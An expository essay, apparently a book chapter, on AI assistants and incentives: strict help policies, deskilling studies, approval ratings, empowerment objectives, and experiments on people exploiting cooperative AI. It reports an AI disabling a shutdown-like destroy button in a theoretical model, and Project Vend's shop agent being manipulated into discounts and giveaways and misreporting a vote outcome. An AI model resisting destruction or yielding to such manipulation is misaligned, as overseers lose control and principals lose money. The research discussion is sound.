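All of these rules face the same objection. Suppose an assistant has promised Ada and Ben equal help, and on Friday Ben is in serious trouble. As before, the assistant will want to give him some of Ada's share. It made the promise only to improve people's lives, and keeping it now seems to make Ben's worse. If the assistant keeps its promise anyway, it seems to care about something besides welfare.

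The usual reply is that the assistant should choose the best *policy* instead of the best act on each occasion. The best policy is the way of responding to people in Ben's position that would do the most good if the assistant always followed it and everyone knew that. Welfare is still its only goal, but it also considers how people's expectations of it affect their behavior. The father with the newspaper does the most good this morning by waking his daughter, but a policy of never waking her would do more, provided she believed he would stick to it.

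The best policy isn't necessarily a harsh one. In an earlier variation on the example, a coin toss decided whether Ada or Ben lost everything they had produced. The assistant could see how much each had left but not how hard they had worked. Now let it choose in advance how much of the gap between them to close:

| Share of the gap it closes | Effort of each | Total for the lucky one | Total for the unlucky one | Expected payoff |
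|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.472 |
| Half | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.61 | −0.435 |
| All | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | −0.448 |

Closing half the gap is the best of these policies, but an assistant that made a new decision every Friday would always close the whole gap. To stick to half, it needs either a design that makes it judge whole policies or an outside limit on what it can do on Fridays.

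The reply depends on people being able to predict the assistant. If nobody knows how it divides its help, refusing Ben can't have made anyone work harder this week, and it can only improve future behaviour if people hear about it. A strict policy kept secret therefore causes the suffering without improving anyone's behaviour. A strict policy also has no benefit if one person has the assistant to themselves, wants what it wants for them, and can have as much help as they need.

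Designers can also write exceptions into the rule. An exception does little damage to people's incentives if they can't cause or fake the situation it covers. An assistant could safely promise extra help after an earthquake, but a promise of extra help to anyone who feels overwhelmed would be much easier to abuse. Economists use the term *tagging* for programmes that give help based on a characteristic people can't easily change, such as old age. Currie and Gahvari warn that many such characteristics are less fixed than they look, and that proving a disability can be very costly.

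Strict conditions can also exclude people who should get help. Currie and Gahvari find that onerous rules for getting benefits often screen out the most disadvantaged of the intended recipients, and that small changes in the rules can greatly affect how many people apply. Someone in a crisis may be the least able to show that they qualify for an exception.

A strict rule can still harm people whose needs nobody foresaw. Suppose the rule makes each of 100 users better off by 0.02 units a week, or 104 units a year across all of them, and refusing someone in a real emergency makes that person worse off by 50 units. The rule is worth keeping if this happens twice a year but not if it happens three times. When the designers estimate how often it will happen, they are likely to leave out the emergencies they haven't thought of, so they will tend to make the rule too strict. The loss also falls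 on one or two people, who may have done nothing to cause it, while the gain is spread thinly over all 100.

An emergency that neither the assistant's designers nor the person in trouble foresaw is, in one respect, the safest kind in which to make an exception, because the person can't have neglected precautions in order to get help. The assistant could help them in full and then have its designers add the case to the published rule. But once people learn that it makes exceptions for unusual emergencies, some will describe ordinary ones as unusual, and the assistant will again have to judge who is telling the truth.

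## Whether constant help makes people dependent

The devices described so far discourage people from doing less in order to attract help. But people may also do less simply because help is available, without trying to influence anyone. If this goes on long enough, they may be unable to manage when the help stops.

"Dependence" can mean several things. Someone may sensibly decide that a task isn't worth doing herself. She may lose a skill because she no longer uses it, or never learn it. Or she may stop trying because she has learned from experience that nothing she does makes a difference, which psychologists call *learned helplessness*. An assistant can easily lead people to save effort, and it can keep them from learning, but it is much less likely to cause learned helplessness.

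### Saving effort

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out herself. A right answer is worth γ to her, a wrong one costs her β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and she is right with probability P_H, accepting is worth P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β. Working it out is worth P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ. She therefore accepts the AI's answer if

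P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose she is choosing a train ticket. The right choice saves her 3 euros, the wrong one costs her 2, and she would pay 50 cents to avoid the effort of comparing the fares herself. She would be right 85% of the time and the assistant 80%. Accepting its choice is worth 2.00 euros on average and comparing the fares is worth 1.75, so she accepts. She would accept as long as the assistant was right at least 75% of the time. If the stakes were ten times as high, that threshold would rise to 84%, so she would compare the fares herself.

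Holstein and colleagues call it overreliance when people accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are. The term seems fair when the mistakes harm someone else, as when a doctor saves effort and a patient suffers. But the woman with the ticket is the only one affected by her choice, and an assistant that cared about her welfare would make the same choice for her. The model leaves out anything she might learn by comparing fares. If the practice were worth more than 25 cents to her later, she would be better off doing it herself.

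An employer who wants people to think for themselves could pay a bonus for right answers they work out on their own. In the model, a bonus of λ/P_H, or 59 cents in the ticket example, exactly offsets the effort. Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images with advice from an AI. The most anyone could earn was £1.80 under any of the payment rules.

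| Pay for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Chose to work it out, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 51% | 17% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for working it out | 13% | 45% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for working it out when the AI was unsure | 20% | 32% | 65.3% |

The targeted bonus helped most with images that people identify better than the AI does, raising accuracy from 50% to 57%. The flat bonus slightly reduced accuracy overall. Some of the answers that matched the AI's must have been reached honestly, since people and the AI often agree. But paying people to be independent also gives them a reason to appear independent, and several participants admitted that they chose to work out an image only to collect the bonus.

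### What people can do once the help stops

Someone who accepts the assistant's choice of ticket can still compare fares if she has to. The more serious worry is that people who hand over their work will become worse at it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and a comparison group had no AI. GPT-5 already had the answer to each problem and gave it to anyone who asked. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and set three more problems.

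| Task | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Gap in standard deviations | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak solvers with the AI could pass by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The repeat study tested everyone without AI beforehand. In that study, the gap in solved problems shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

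In the repeat, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and this subgroup later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the type of help may not have caused the difference.

The comparison group had just had more practice, which is a likelier explanation than people forgetting fractions in fifteen minutes. Participants' pay also didn't depend on their answers, so those who had lost a convenient tool had little reason to keep trying. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

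In two other trials, people who used AI while learning something new did worse when they later had to work without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that, among the 52 developers, the AI group scored 17% lower on a later unaided test, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, and had not finished the work significantly faster. Those who had delegated the work to the AI did worst. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised students' scores in maths practice by 48%, but they then did 17% worse than other students in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm.

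For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Only some could use AI. Everyone then took a test without help, and the students who had had access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations).

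Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. About 9%, probably only six or seven students, just had it do the writing. Graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than anyone else's.

Other studies found little change in either direction. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no harm after the AI was removed, and a modest gain for less educated people in a follow-up exercise, though it measured only short-run performance. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with AI help finished a round of a board game with 27 of 64 discs, compared with 22 for people without it, but had no reliable advantage in later rounds without help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports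 that ChatGPT improved essays in an experiment with 117 people but made no detectable difference to what the writers learnt.

The time students spend working may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and most students used all of it, with or without AI. Outside an experiment, a student with an assistant can stop sooner. They cite research on Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored the same as those students.

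The type of help also matters. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same tool, for example by making it withhold answers or by requiring learners to take notes. In four, steering people to do more of the thinking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

Making help more expensive might have a similar effect. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it was cheap. They improved by 1.32 points on the study's measure with cheap help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.95 with none, but the evidence for a real difference is weak.

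These studies mostly concern skills that people were still learning or practising. There is less evidence that help erodes skills people already have. Liu and colleagues cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, but it was observational, so something other than AI could explain its results. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were true. Their unaided accuracy on new items, measured just after they had used AI, fell by about 7.7 percentage points from one session to the next. Their accuracy before using AI also fell, by 3.5 points, and the paper suggests that tiredness may be part of the reason. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that recent experiments don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

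### Learned helplessness

Some people in the experiments by Liu and colleagues gave up more readily after losing the AI, but "learned helplessness" has a narrower meaning than giving up readily. Seligman and Maier began the experiments behind the term as graduate students in the 1960s, and they recount them with Baratta in *From helplessness to controllability* (2023).

One group of dogs received electric shocks that they could end by pressing a panel. A second group received shocks at the same times and for the same duration but couldn't end them, and a third group received none. The researchers later put the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. The first and third groups learnt to escape, but the second didn't. Dogs that learnt to end shocks before receiving ones they couldn't control didn't become passive.

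Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learnt that a shock was equally likely to end whatever they did. They therefore predicted that an animal given food regardless of its behaviour would later be slower to learn how to get food. If they were right, an assistant that supplied everything unasked might make people passive too.

Later research on the brain, mostly in rats, led them to reverse the explanation. Prolonged shocks are enough to cause passivity, because they strongly activate cells in the brainstem that release serotonin. If the animal finds that it can end the shocks, circuits at the front of the brain detect this and dampen the response. So passivity needn't be learnt, but the animals that stay active have learnt that they have control.

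On this account, helplessness requires a prolonged unpleasant experience, and an assistant's help isn't one. A person also controls most of the help she gets, because the assistant answers when she asks and otherwise leaves her alone. She learns that asking works, which may make her reliant on the assistant but doesn't teach her that her actions are useless. A closer parallel would be an assistant that kept doing something she hated, no matter what she told it.

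The revised theory does suggest a milder concern. If overcoming difficulties protects people against later setbacks, an assistant that removed every difficulty could take that protection away. But this is speculative, because shocks in a laboratory are very different from help with homework.

### Why approval is a poor guide

If people disliked help that left them worse off, the assistant could tell from their ratings that it should stop. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do dislike such help by studying conversations with Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. Losing a skill isn't enough, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate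 by the stars is not disempowered.

Sharma and colleagues mainly looked for conversations with the *potential* to disempower users, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. In some, users asked for the exact wording of one romantic message after another and seemed to send what the AI wrote. The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

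About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, and fewer had severe potential to distort values or actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues rated dependence separately, as a risk factor. The severe cases of dependence included people who asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe dependence had no working support from other people. The transcripts can't show whether the AI made these users dependent or whether they turned to it because they were already struggling.

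The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But users gave well below average ratings to conversations in which they had acted against their values or judgement, often by sending a message they then regretted.

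These comparisons don't prove that people prefer disempowering answers, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated different ones. But ratings are likely to miss this kind of harm, because people usually give them before the consequences arrive, and someone who has come to believe something false can't mark the assistant down for it. People also find it hard to judge how much they would have learnt without help. In the study by Contractor and Reyes, students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real effect.

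A thumbs up is good evidence of what a person wants now but weak evidence of her welfare over time. An assistant that learns only from these ratings will tend to serve her present wishes, even if its designers meant it to serve her welfare. Asking her a month later whether she is still glad of the help would reveal some regrets, but not false beliefs she still holds.

### Should a kind assistant hold back?

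An assistant that maximised welfare would accept a lot of dependence. Suppose a woman could learn to do a task with ten hours of extra effort. She will need it done 1,000 times, and if she hasn't learned it, she loses an hour each time the assistant is unavailable. Learning is worthwhile only if the assistant is unavailable more than 1% of the time. For many skills, it won't be unavailable that often, so it should do the task for her.

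This calculation undervalues skills that other skills depend on. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra. People may also need a skill to check the assistant's work, and Shen and Tamkin found that developers who had used AI were worse at reading code and finding errors in it. For skills like these, an assistant that takes the user's future ability into account should sometimes give a hint when the user wants an answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to a good mentor, who knows when not to help.

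Many adults would resent an assistant that held back help to keep them from becoming dependent. A woman who needs a letter translated while she looks after a sick child doesn't want a vocabulary exercise. She knows how tired she is, and probably knows better than the assistant whether she will need the language again. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even if it means well. She could also get the translation by inventing an urgent deadline, as people have reason to do with any paternalistic helper. Two of the six steering experiments found no clear benefit, so the assistant can't be confident that holding back will help her.

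The assistant could avoid much of this conflict by asking a student in advance which skills she wants to keep. She might choose to get only hints until her exam, with any change to this setting taking effect the next day. If she then asked for a full answer, the assistant would refuse because of her own earlier decision, which is easier to defend than refusing because of its own theory of what is good for her. The case for holding back without permission is stronger for young children, who can't yet judge what they will need. Gentler methods than refusal also exist. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) finds that people hand less of their thinking to an AI when they get feedback that prompts them to reflect on doing so.

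### Protecting people's power to reach their own goals

Some researchers want assistants to try to keep many goals within a person's reach and let her choose among them, without judging what is good for her at all. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops a possible version of this objective.

They start with C(g), the probability that a person would reach goal g if she had it, reduced a little for any delay. Her power, measured in bits, is

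I = log₂ (the sum over all possible goals of C(g)^ζ),

where ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. Someone who can reliably reach any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power. If she had only an even chance of reaching whichever goal she chose, she would have 1 bit. Extra options therefore add little if she can't count on them.

For several people, the robot maximises

P = −log₂ (the sum over all people of 2^(−ξI)),

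where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2. If one had 5 bits and the other 1, the score would be only 0.91, although the bits still add up to six. The full objective also combines scores over time and allows for uncertainty.

This robot doesn't try to find out what people want, so nobody can gain by misreporting their tastes. But it favours people with little power, so if Ada shared it with Ben, she would have a reason to seem weak or to neglect her own abilities. The nephew who worked one afternoon a week would benefit too. Heitzig and Potham allow for people adapting to the robot's past actions, but don't assume that people work out its policy and respond in the way that suits them best.

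The objective doesn't automatically prevent dependence either, because it counts power that comes from the robot's help. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might break down at any time. Suppose an assistant that does everything for a woman lets her reliably reach 16 goals, but if it failed she could reach only two. If it spent some of its time teaching her, she could reach eight goals with or without it. Consider a single future moment, and let p be the chance that the assistant has failed by then. With ξ and the corresponding weights for time and uncertainty all set to 1, the robot minimises the average of 2^(−I), which here is one divided by the number of goals. Teaching is better if

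(1 − p)/16 + p/2 > 1/8,

which means that p must be greater than one in seven. Designers who wanted people to keep more of their skills could make the assistant assume a higher chance of failure than the real one.

Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot that can commit to a policy in advance, and one perfectly rational person who isn't sure what it will do. They prove that the robot can do no better than to commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. This usually increases the person's power because she can plan around it, just as a regular bus is more useful with a published timetable. Such a commitment wouldn't help the father with the newspaper, because the policy he would have followed anyway is to wake his daughter.

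The robot also has a reason to check its instructions. In one of their examples, a person gives the wrong order or the wrong confirmation 10% of the time, and cares slightly about delay. The best plan is to ask her to confirm once. By their formula, this raises her chance of getting what she wants, adjusted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly.

Other consequences are less welcome. In most versions of another example, the robot lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently reduce their power. Heitzig and Potham also think the robot might encourage false beliefs about how other people will behave, if those beliefs helped everyone reach their goals. All these results come from small theoretical models, and the researchers call for experiments and independent attempts to find flaws.

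Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried a simpler version of the idea on real programmers. They trained an assistant to write only the predictable part of the next code and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. To create training examples, they had a language model estimate how likely each next piece of text was in code that people had written, and kept the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the combined probability is 0.77 after three and 0.31 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

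Eighteen people compared this assistant with a strong alternative, and 78% preferred it. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but they accepted a larger share of them and later deleted less of what they had accepted. In tests where another language model played the programmer, the success rate on hard problems was nearly three times as high as with an assistant trained in a more standard way. Here, people preferred the assistant that left them more control over the work, but approval and control did not go together in many of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

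The people in this study still made the decisions, but the assistant wrote the routine code. An experienced programmer loses little from this. A beginner may need to write routine code many times before she can make the decisions well. Ellis and colleagues measured how people worked with the assistant, not how well they could program without it.

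## What experiments and deployments show

In games where people could gain by cheating an anonymous stranger, many cooperate instead. Most of the models in the earlier sections leave out this restraint and assume that people take advantage of a helper whenever they can gain from it. However, people may not show a machine the same restraint they show each other.

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments to test whether people exploit AI. They recruited about 2,000 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Participants knew whether they were playing against a person or an AI. The researchers made the AI copy how people had behaved in the same game, so it wasn't unusually kind.

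### Returning a machine's favour

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either gives both of them 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so taking the 100 points earned the second player 60 cents more than sharing.

When the first player had trusted them, 75% of second players shared the points if that player was a person, but only 34% did if it was an AI. 83% had predicted that the AI would cooperate, compared with 79% for a person, so they hadn't expected the AI to be less trusting.

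| Decision | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that both players get nothing if they both cheat. The evidence from these two games is weaker than it looks in the table, because Karpus and colleagues tested only for a fall in cooperation. If they had tested for a change in either direction, both results would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But the result for second players in the Trust game is far too large to be due to chance.

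In Stag Hunt, a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 50 points instead of 100, but the partner gets nothing, so the cheat still finishes ahead. People cooperated with the AI almost as often as with a person, and the small difference could be due to chance. They didn't seem willing to give up much money just to beat a machine. First players in the Trust game also stood to gain if the other player cooperated, and they cooperated with the AI as often as with a person.

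These results are encouraging for an assistant that serves one person and shares her goal. She gains nothing by deceiving it, and they give little reason to think she would do so out of spite.

The first player in the Trust game might cooperate only to earn more, so Karpus and colleagues designed another game, Reciprocity, in which the first player does the second a favour that can't earn the first anything extra. The second player then chooses between a dollar each and two dollars for themselves. When the favour came from a person, 43% shared the money, compared with 22% when it came from an AI. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty when the other player was an AI.

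By the definition used so far, it isn't clear that these people exploited anyone. Exploitation requires the helper to do worse by its own objective, and the researchers described the AI as a player with its own points to earn. A pure assistant would have no use for points. If its only goal were the welfare of the second player in the Trust game, her taking all 100 would serve that goal best. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be rational.

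The experiments are more relevant when exploiting a machine also leaves another person worse off, as when an assistant divides its time between two people. They suggest that the guilt that keeps many people from cheating each other directly may be weaker when they interact through a machine. Karpus and colleagues also warn that people may exploit AI more readily if companies and governments announce that it will always be benevolent.

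### The United States and Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan in the summer of 2021 and compared the results with those of 604 Americans from the first study.

| Who cooperated | United States: with a person / with an AI | Japan: with a person / with an AI |
|---|---|---|
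| Second players in the Trust game | 75% / 34% | 66% / 56% |
| Players in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% / 36% | 41% / 42% |

The evidence doesn't quite establish the abstract's claim that algorithm exploitation, the tendency to take advantage of a cooperative machine more than of a cooperative person, is "absent in Japan". The researchers combined second players in the Trust game with players in the prisoner's dilemma who expected their partner to cooperate. In this group, 69% of Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 61% with an AI. If the true gap is that size, a study this large had only a 23% chance of detecting it.

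There is better evidence that the gap is *smaller* in Japan. The difference between the two countries is unlikely to be due to chance in the Trust game, but it could easily be in the prisoner's dilemma.

Americans who had taken advantage of an AI also felt less guilty than those who had taken advantage of a person. Their average ratings were 0.7 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 6. Japanese participants' average was 2.5 for an AI and about the same for a person. Karpus and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may be more likely to believe that robots can have feelings, may worry more about their reputation even with a machine, or may think of someone who benefits from the machine's success. They didn't test these explanations, and guilt may not have caused the difference in behaviour.

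Whatever the reason, the American results aren't universal. A company that used data from only one country to estimate how often its users would take advantage of an assistant could be badly wrong.

### When a person gets the machine's earnings

In the games in Japan, the AI's points were worth nothing to anyone else. In four of the 2021 experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. People were still keen to exploit it in the Trust game. But an institution is rather abstract, and people might treat a machine better if they knew a particular person would lose money.

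The study of Japan cites research suggesting that people share more with a computer when they know that its earnings determine another person's pay.

An assistant might therefore reduce exploitation a little by telling people who else is waiting. A flatmate who asks for a sixth hour of help might reconsider if the assistant replied that Ben would lose his fifth hour. This wouldn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it would take almost no effort to try.

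### Kind machines and fair ones

How a machine cooperates also seems to matter. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played with AI agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. People cooperated with the fair agents as often as they do with each other, but less often with the selfish and purely cooperative ones. This was true even though the fair agents sometimes broke promises they had made before the game.

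One possible reason is that people don't feel they owe anything to a machine that would have been kind regardless. Karpus and colleagues similarly propose that people may assume a person who cooperates considered being selfish and decided against it, but may think a machine is only doing what its designers built it to do, so they see no sacrifice to repay.

People can also behave differently if they expect to meet the same machine again. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and chatted with it either before every round or only at the start of each series. Cooperation was high. The experiment is more realistic in one respect than a single round of the Trust game, because most people who use an assistant use it many times. But repetition also lets a partner punish cheating, which a pure assistant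 would be reluctant to do.

### When only one player has an assistant

The AIs in the experiments above were players. An AI assistant can also affect how people treat each other, particularly if only some of them have one. Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, paired people to play the Trust game or the prisoner's dilemma. In some pairs, one player could ask a chatbot for advice, and both players knew this. The chatbot was a small version of Llama 3, an open model, and people followed its advice about two thirds of the time.

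Among the 484 people who completed the study properly, the assistant made no statistically significant difference to cooperation, though it may still have had an effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, 48% of first players cooperated when nobody had an assistant, compared with 28% when they had one themselves. One group had 44 people and the other had 50, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

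The assistant did affect what people expected. Among second players in the Trust game whose partner had trusted them, 82% had predicted their partner's cooperation when neither player had an assistant, compared with 53% when only the partner had one. These groups were very small, at 22 and 19 people. In the prisoner's dilemma, players without an assistant also rated people who had one as more competitive than those people rated their own opponents.

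Such suspicion could itself do some damage. If Ada believes that Ben's assistant is helping him get more than his share of something they both use, she might exaggerate her needs to protect herself, even if Ben has been honest. Carol did something similar in the heating example when she asked for 25 degrees after Ada had asked for 15.

### Can unconditional help make people kinder?

The evidence so far suggests that at least some people take advantage of kind machines, but a theoretical model points the other way. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models a population of people and machines who meet and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other b units. A "Samaritan" machine always does this. A "discriminatory" machine does it only for people who cooperate, and it never misjudges them.

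From time to time, a person compares their payoff with that of another player, who may be a machine, and copies that player's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (the other player's payoff − their own))).

β measures how much people care about success when they decide whom to copy. A person has a 48% chance of copying someone who earned one unit less than they did if β is 0.1, and an 8% chance if β is 2.5.

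Now suppose that b is 2, the population is very large and anyone can meet anyone. If the population starts with some cooperators and some cheats, the equations in the paper lead to these long-run shares of people who cooperate:

| Machines as a share of the population | Samaritans, β = 0.1 | Samaritans, β = 2.5 | Discriminatory machines, either β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
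| 60% | 100% | 13% | 100% |

Discriminatory machines encourage cooperation by giving 2 to anyone who cooperates and nothing to anyone who cheats. A person gives up 1 each time they cooperate, so cooperating is the better choice if more than half of the players are machines.

Samaritans give a cheat just as much as a cooperator, and the cheat also keeps the 1 unit that a cooperator gives up, so the cheat always ends up with more. Samaritans help only by setting an example, which works if people copy others without much regard for who is doing better.

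Under the formula, people in a population with a small β copy whoever they compare themselves with almost half of the time, whether that player did well or badly. Booker and colleagues describe such a population as a slow-moving society that views change with caution, but the formula doesn't make these people slow to change, and "easily led" might describe them better.

The result also depends on people copying machines at all, and a person who thought "it's only helping because it's a machine" might not. If people copied only each other, the Samaritans would have no influence as role models, and cheating would spread because cheaters do better. In *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, the journal version of the study, Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024) find that when people can tell machines from humans, cooperation increases if people disregard how well the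 machines do.

The experiments by Karpus and colleagues show that many people respond to a machine's kindness by taking the money, at least at first. This doesn't refute the model, because participants played once and had no chance to pick up habits from the AI. Booker and colleagues call for large behavioural experiments in different countries to test their predictions. It would be useful to test whether people who have spent a month with a generous assistant become more generous to other people.

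The model also leaves out scarcity. Its Samaritans never run out of help, so cheating one doesn't leave less for anyone else.

### The shop that couldn't refuse a discount

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where customers put it under this kind of pressure. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month or so. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the messaging service Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

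The customers, mostly Anthropic employees, soon talked it into handing out many discount codes, and it let other people use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when almost all of its customers were staff, it agreed that this was a good point. It later announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

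This was exploitation because the customers gained by steering the model while it did worse at its assigned task of making money. But Claudius was supposed to serve the shop, so it wasn't a pure assistant, though it behaved as if it also worked for whichever customer was talking to it. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests.

Many of the shop's problems had nothing to do with exploitation. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the model only noted the request for later. The shop lost the most value when the model bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Customers had encouraged the craze for cubes, but the model set the prices without researching them.

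### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's follow-up *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a more successful shop. Newer versions of Claude ran it, with better tools for tracking customers and costs. By the end, the shop rarely had a week in which it lost money.

One of the changes was to put a second AI agent, called Seymour Cash, in charge of the first as chief executive. Financial decisions needed its approval. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused.

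The supervisor ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and, according to Anthropic, had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite the supervisor. A supervisor is unlikely to help much if it is as easy to persuade as the shopkeeper.

Procedures worked better. Before quoting a price for a new product, Claudius now had to look up what it would cost and how long it would take to arrive. Prices went up and promised delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic. A rule like this keeps the model from promising something before it has checked the cost, without requiring it to be any less kind.

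It is hard to say how much each change helped, partly because the customers changed too. Anthropic reports that its employees had grown tired of pushing for discounts. Fewer discounts could mean the model had become firmer, people had stopped asking, or both.

Some employees moved on to other tricks. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one claimed without evidence that their entire part of the company supported a particular name, and Claudius accepted the claim. After another suggestion, it announced that a different employee, whose name was now part of the winning entry, had been elected the actual chief executive. The staff running the project had to step in. This is a small example of misreporting to a system meant to combine several people's wishes, and it required no knowledge of voting theory.

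The shop did even worse outside the company. Anthropic invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. The tests show that people can exploit the agent without technical skill, but not how often ordinary customers would try, because the reporters, like many of the Anthropic employees, were looking for weaknesses.

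### Shops that lost money without being exploited

Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses managed by AI. Most of these businesses' losses seem to have causes other than exploitation.

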